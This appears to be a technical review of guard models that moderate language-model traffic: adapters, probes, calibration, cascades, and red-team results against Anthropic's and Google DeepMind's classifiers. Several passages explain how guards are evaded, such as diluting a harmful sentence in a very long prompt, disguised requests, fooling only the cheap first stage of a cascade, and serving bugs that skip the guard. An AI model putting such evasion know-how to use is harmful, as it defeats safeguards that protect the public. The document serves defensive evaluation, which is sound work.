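The owner of a closed model can build any of these guards, but its customers generally can't. Ordinary LoRA is a partial exception. Greenewald and colleagues mention that OpenAI and other companies sell LoRA fine-tuning as a service, which a customer could use to train a guard that writes its verdict as text, without seeing the weights. The customer would depend on the provider to keep that version of the model available, and would probably pay for every check as a separate request.

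Organisations that run open models on their own machines have the access an adapter requires. The hospitals and government offices in Zhang's study run models locally partly to keep patients' and citizens' data away from outside companies. They also have little spare hardware, so an adapter suits them better than it suits customers of a rented chatbot.

### When the host changes

An adapter is trained for one version of one host. Its matrices must fit the shapes of the host's, which often change in a new model generation. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personal phone adapters, describes an upgrade to a model with fewer layers, a different type of attention in three quarters of them, and a larger vocabulary with different token numbers. The old adapter cannot attach to many of the new layers. IBM therefore lists separate versions of its Guardian adapters for Granite 4.0 Micro and Granite 4.1.

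If an update changes only the model's weights and keeps its architecture, the old adapter still loads, but it may no longer work. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports a test in which an adapter trained on Llama 3.1 8B was attached to versions of the model trained on further text. The results depended on the kind of update.

An adapter learns a correction to particular internal vectors in the host model. If an update to the host changes those vectors, the correction may no longer fit, even if the update made the host better at its main task. This failure is more dangerous than a mismatch in shape, which stops the adapter from loading, because the guard can load normally and miss more harm without producing an error message.

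Even a small shift could move scores across the threshold, as happened between LoRA-Guard's training runs. After any change to the host, including a fine-tune for a new tone or product, an operator should retest the guard on labelled examples and reset the threshold. Probes and side networks need the same test because they also read the host's internal vectors. Replacing a side network like Apple's would also mean repeating its long initial training.

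Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, also changes the host slightly. Developers can train an adapter on a quantised model. Chen and colleagues describe QLoRA, which does this by keeping the host in a compressed format and the adapter at higher precision. An operator who plans to quantise the host can therefore train the guard on the compressed version, or at least test it there. Quantisation also reduces the memory a separate guard model needs. At half a byte per parameter, a standalone 8B guard needs 4 GB instead of 16, although an adapter is still far smaller.

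A standalone guard avoids these problems because its weights stay the same when the host changes. It may be less accurate on a new host that writes differently, so it still needs testing, but it can run without retraining. A company with three different hosts could maintain one standalone guard for all of them instead of training, testing and setting thresholds for three adapters.

The memory comparison also changes when several hosts share a guard. If ten servers each hold a 16 GB host, one shared 8B guard adds 10% to the total memory for weights, compared with 100% if every server has its own. The shared guard still does 40 trillion operations for each exchange in the example. At the A6000's theoretical peak, one card could check just under four exchanges per second, so a busy service would need several copies of the guard.

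## Robustness to unfamiliar inputs and deliberate evasion

A guard can score well on test data from the same source as its training data and still do badly on a live service, where users write about other subjects and some try to get past it. Developers can use a fixed dataset from a new source to measure how a guard handles unfamiliar text, but to measure resistance to evasion, they need people who try something else when an attempt fails.

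### LoRA-Guard on data from other sources

Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard only on BeaverTails. The questions in BeaverTails come from a collection of deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers, and an older model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all the responses. They then tested the guards on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, keeping the threshold at 0.5. LoRA-Guard's figures are again medians over three seeds, with the difference between the highest and lowest results in brackets.

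| Guard | OpenAI Moderation: AUPRC | Recall | False positive rate | ToxicChat: AUPRC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, 1B host | 0.85 (0.02) | 0.54 (0.12) | 0.52 (0.16) | 0.30 (0.03) | 0.38 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.04) |
| LoRA-Guard, 3B host | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.51 (0.22) | 0.47 (0.29) | 0.40 (0.03) | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.03 (0.02) |
| LoRA-Guard, 8B host | 0.86 (0.03) | 0.56 (0.20) | 0.51 (0.29) | 0.36 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.16) | 0.05 (0.06) |
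| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.21 | – |

On OpenAI Moderation, LoRA-Guard loses the lead it had on BeaverTails. With the 8B host, it flags 56% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of the safe ones, so its labels are hardly better than guesses. Elesedy and colleagues suspect that it learned BeaverTails' low threshold for calling something unsafe. But a low threshold should also raise recall, and LoRA-Guard catches fewer unsafe prompts than Llama Guard 3. The format may have contributed, since every BeaverTails example contains a question and an answer, while OpenAI Moderation has only prompts.

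The reported figures on this dataset are also inconsistent. Precision, recall and the false positive rate jointly determine what share of the test items is unsafe. Llama Guard 3's figures imply about 61%, while LoRA-Guard's, with a precision of 0.83, imply about 82%, although the team describes only one version of the dataset. Taking medians over seeds can't explain a difference this large. If the 61% share, the precision and the recall are all correct, the false positive rate on the 8B host would be about 0.18, not the reported 0.51. If 82% is correct, random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.82, so the reported 0.86 would be poor. The exact false positive rate is therefore uncertain, but a recall of 0.56 is low in either case.

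Copies of a guard trained with different seeds also differ more from each other on unfamiliar data. On the 8B host, the false positive rate varied by 0.06 on BeaverTails and by 0.29 on OpenAI Moderation, although AUPRC varied by only 0.01 and 0.03. An operator who sets the threshold on BeaverTails therefore learns little about false alarms on a real service. To enforce a strict limit on false alarms, the operator needs many safe messages from the service itself. In a sample of 1,000 of these messages, a guard with a true false positive rate of 1% would raise 10 false alarms on average, but it could easily raise 4 or 17 by chance.

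LoRA-Guard and Llama Guard 3 both do poorly on ToxicChat. Elesedy and colleagues noticed that many of the unsafe prompts had received a refusal, so they tried scoring the prompts alone, but this helped only slightly. Leaving out the jailbreak attempts didn't help. They conclude that ToxicChat's real user queries probably differ too much from BeaverTails, and they expect that Llama Guard's training data also resembles BeaverTails. The adapters are unlikely to be the cause, because LR-GUARD, which also uses a LoRA adapter, reached an F1 of 83.7 after training on ToxicChat examples, while LoRA-Guard's best median was 46.

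A large host may help a guard cope with unfamiliar text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) describes a guard that Anthropic made by retraining a copy of only the last layer of a Claude model to detect requests about biological weapons. On new kinds of attack, it did about as well as a standalone classifier that needs roughly a quarter of the host's computation. Yet its validation loss was much higher than that of fully trained classifiers with the same test results. The team attributes this to the larger model's representations generalising better. LR-GUARD's results fit this explanation, since its lead over a small encoder was larger on data from unfamiliar sources.

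### Overconfident scores

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among the labels it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

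Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, and N is the total. If a guard labels 100 prompts with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, that bin's gap is 15 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 datasets. The guards date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. The team considers anything above 10% poor. The two Aegis-Guard adapters averaged about 22% on prompts, compared with 28.5% for the original Llama Guard they were built on. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels with over 90% confidence, including many wrong ones.

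WildGuard classified a set of jailbreak prompts accurately, with an F1 of 92.8, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. An adapter guard usually judges responses from a single host model, so its developers can calibrate it for that model.

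Liu and colleagues also tested corrections that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling, which worked best for responses, divides the guard's raw scores by a constant fitted on labelled examples. This makes its confidence more realistic but doesn't change the ranking or move any item across the 0.5 threshold, so it couldn't fix LoRA-Guard's misplaced threshold. Contextual calibration, which worked better for prompts, uses an input with no real content to estimate the guard's bias towards one label, then corrects for that bias. It therefore needs no labelled data.

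### Whether the host and its guard fail together

A jailbreak succeeds if the host gives a harmful answer and the guard lets it through. With a standalone guard, an attacker has to mislead two different models. If the guard uses the host's own weights or internal states, wording that misleads the host might also mislead the guard. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say their own probes could do worse under direct attack, partly because the probes are integrated into the model being attacked.

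To answer a disguised request usefully, the host model has to infer its real meaning, so the model's internal states should contain that meaning. A guard that reads those states could then detect a request that looks harmless as text, whereas a small standalone guard might be unable to decode the request at all.

These arguments predict different results. If the host and guard share weaknesses, the guard should miss a larger share of the attacks that the host complies with than of those it refuses. If the host's states reveal the meaning of a disguised request, the guard should still work when the host complies, and its advantage over a standalone guard should grow as the disguises get harder to read. A direct test would record whether the host complied with each attack and whether the guard missed it. Suppose the host complies with 20% of attacks and the guard misses 5%. If the failures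 were unrelated, both would fail on 1% of attacks. If both failed on 4%, most of the guard's misses would be on attacks that the host complied with, which are the ones where the operator needs the guard.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured a related overlap between different guards. They trained a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two standalone classifiers, one made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size. The test set was about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. With all three guards set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, which was better than the smaller classifier and almost as good as the larger one.

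The probe's ranking of the exchanges matched the larger classifier's less closely than the two standalone classifiers' rankings matched each other. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two standalone classifiers. This suggests that a probe and a standalone guard miss somewhat different attacks, which is a good reason to use both.

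The team compared guards only with each other, so the results don't establish whether the host and its guard fail on the same inputs. The two standalone classifiers were also similar, since both are fine-tuned language models that read text. A probe on a different model's internal states might have complemented them just as well.

### Paid attackers against Anthropic's combined guard

The main accuracy results for LoRA-Guard, Apple's side network and ToRA come from fixed datasets, so they don't measure how well these guards would perform against someone who changes the attack after each refusal. Anthropic tested a system that combines a probe with a standalone classifier against this kind of attacker.

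The company's first Constitutional Classifiers were two standalone models, one for prompts and one for responses. According to Anthropic, they added 23.7% to the cost of computation, and the new system adds about 1%. In the new system, a linear probe reads the states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and response together. The final score is

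z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

where each z is a raw score, before conversion to a probability.

Red-teamers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one method for getting detailed answers to all of them. Anthropic paid up to $35,000 for a success. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. The table compares the new system with three earlier ones.

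| System | Relative computation | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

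The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

The new system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but finding only one in 198,000 queries is weak evidence that it is more robust. At the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, that many queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the rate of the oldest system in the table, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The saving in computation is much better established. The results suggest that a system with a probe can be about as robust as its predecessor with an eighth of the computation.

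The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic that the system scored without blocking anything. It flagged one request in 2,000, or 0.05%. Few users ask about such weapons with harmful intent, so most of these flags were probably false alarms. The paper compares this rate with the first published system's 0.38%. The older systems that the team itself ran had rates between 0.036% and 0.073%, so the new system is not a clear improvement over those.

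Testers found no attack that worked on all eight questions, but one may still exist. The paid programme also found none against the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The test also covered only a narrow group of harms, and because it tested a combined system, it doesn't show how well the probe would hold up alone. When the team compared the guards separately, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

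Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the serving infrastructure could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound. This risk applies to any guard that shares software with its host. For example, attackers could get past a LoRA guard if the server sometimes fails to switch the adapter on, so an operator should test the whole running system as well as the guard's scores.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

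In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that read the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for a guard to identify because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. The team trained the probes on short prompts and conversations with several messages, then tested them on other kinds of input.

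The table compares two of the probes with two Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt. One probe averages its scores over all tokens. The other, which the team selected for further experiments, takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Test data | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe prompts wrongly flagged** | | | | |
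| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Requests that develop over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
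| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Requests disguised by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

The long prompts show how badly a guard can fail on a kind of input missing from its training data. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a harmful sentence has almost no effect on the average across tokens, so the averaging probe missed nearly every attack. Using the highest score avoids this problem but can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more places where a score can be high by accident. One of the team's other probes, which used the highest single-token scores, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

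Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. Choosing a better probe design took less, and it reduced error more than choosing the best of many training runs. The team trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. This lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical copy, while the best design improved on the averaging probe by 3.9 points. The test error is a weighted average that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

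The results also bear on the dispute over shared weaknesses, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is both the probe's host model and one of the text classifiers. The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did as a text classifier, but twice as many of the disguised requests. So a model's internal states and its written verdicts can fail on different attacks, and reading the states is not always an advantage. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading internal states, because the team trained the probe on labelled attacks and only gave Flash an instruction, and their false positive rates differ.

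Google has since put probes informed by this work into the public version of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger guard

Both companies' systems use a cheap guard on everything and an expensive one on a small share of traffic. If the first guard costs C₁ per exchange, the second costs C₂, and a share f of the traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

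C₁ + f · C₂

Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system flags about 0.05% of all exchanges. Because a first flag leads to another check instead of a refusal, the operator can set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms. The first guard still has to use very little compute. In Anthropic's two-stage system without a probe, only about 10% of exchanges reached the larger classifier, so the small classifier that read everything accounted for 77% of the compute.

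Google DeepMind's version accepts the probe's label if the score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to a Gemini model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found settings at which two stages did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone. They think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes many of the second's false alarms while missing few real attacks.

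That advantage may disappear under attack. If the first guard is confident that a prompt is harmless, the stronger guard never checks it, so an attacker only has to fool the weaker one. The system also can't detect more attacks than the first guard forwards. If the first guard forwards 90% of attacks to the second, which detects 95% of those, the system detects 85.5%. In Anthropic's system, the first guard is a probe that was almost as accurate as the larger classifier, but other small guards may be easier to fool.

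Overconfident scores cause a similar problem even without an attacker. Minko and colleagues put their 147-million-parameter encoder in front of YuFeng-XGuard, a standalone 8-billion-parameter guard, and tested both on PolyGuard's multilingual data.

| Setup | Prompts sent to the large guard | F1 on prompts | Responses sent to the large guard | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
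| Large guard if confidence is below 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Large guard if confidence is below 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| Large guard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Even when the encoder had to be 99% confident to decide a case alone, the combination scored 9 points below the large guard on responses. The encoder must therefore have made some mistakes with at least 99% confidence, and no practical threshold would send those cases to the large guard. Better calibration could help, and Minko and colleagues list it as future work.

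When the host with a LoRA adapter serves as the second guard, each check takes 40 trillion operations for the 2,500-token exchange used in the earlier compute comparison. If a probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to this guard, the average would be about 2.2 trillion operations per exchange, close to the compute needed to run a 395-million-parameter encoder on every exchange. But both stages would then depend on the same host, and any attack that misled both the probe and the adapter would get through. Anthropic's second stage is a separate model, so its red-teaming results don't measure that risk.
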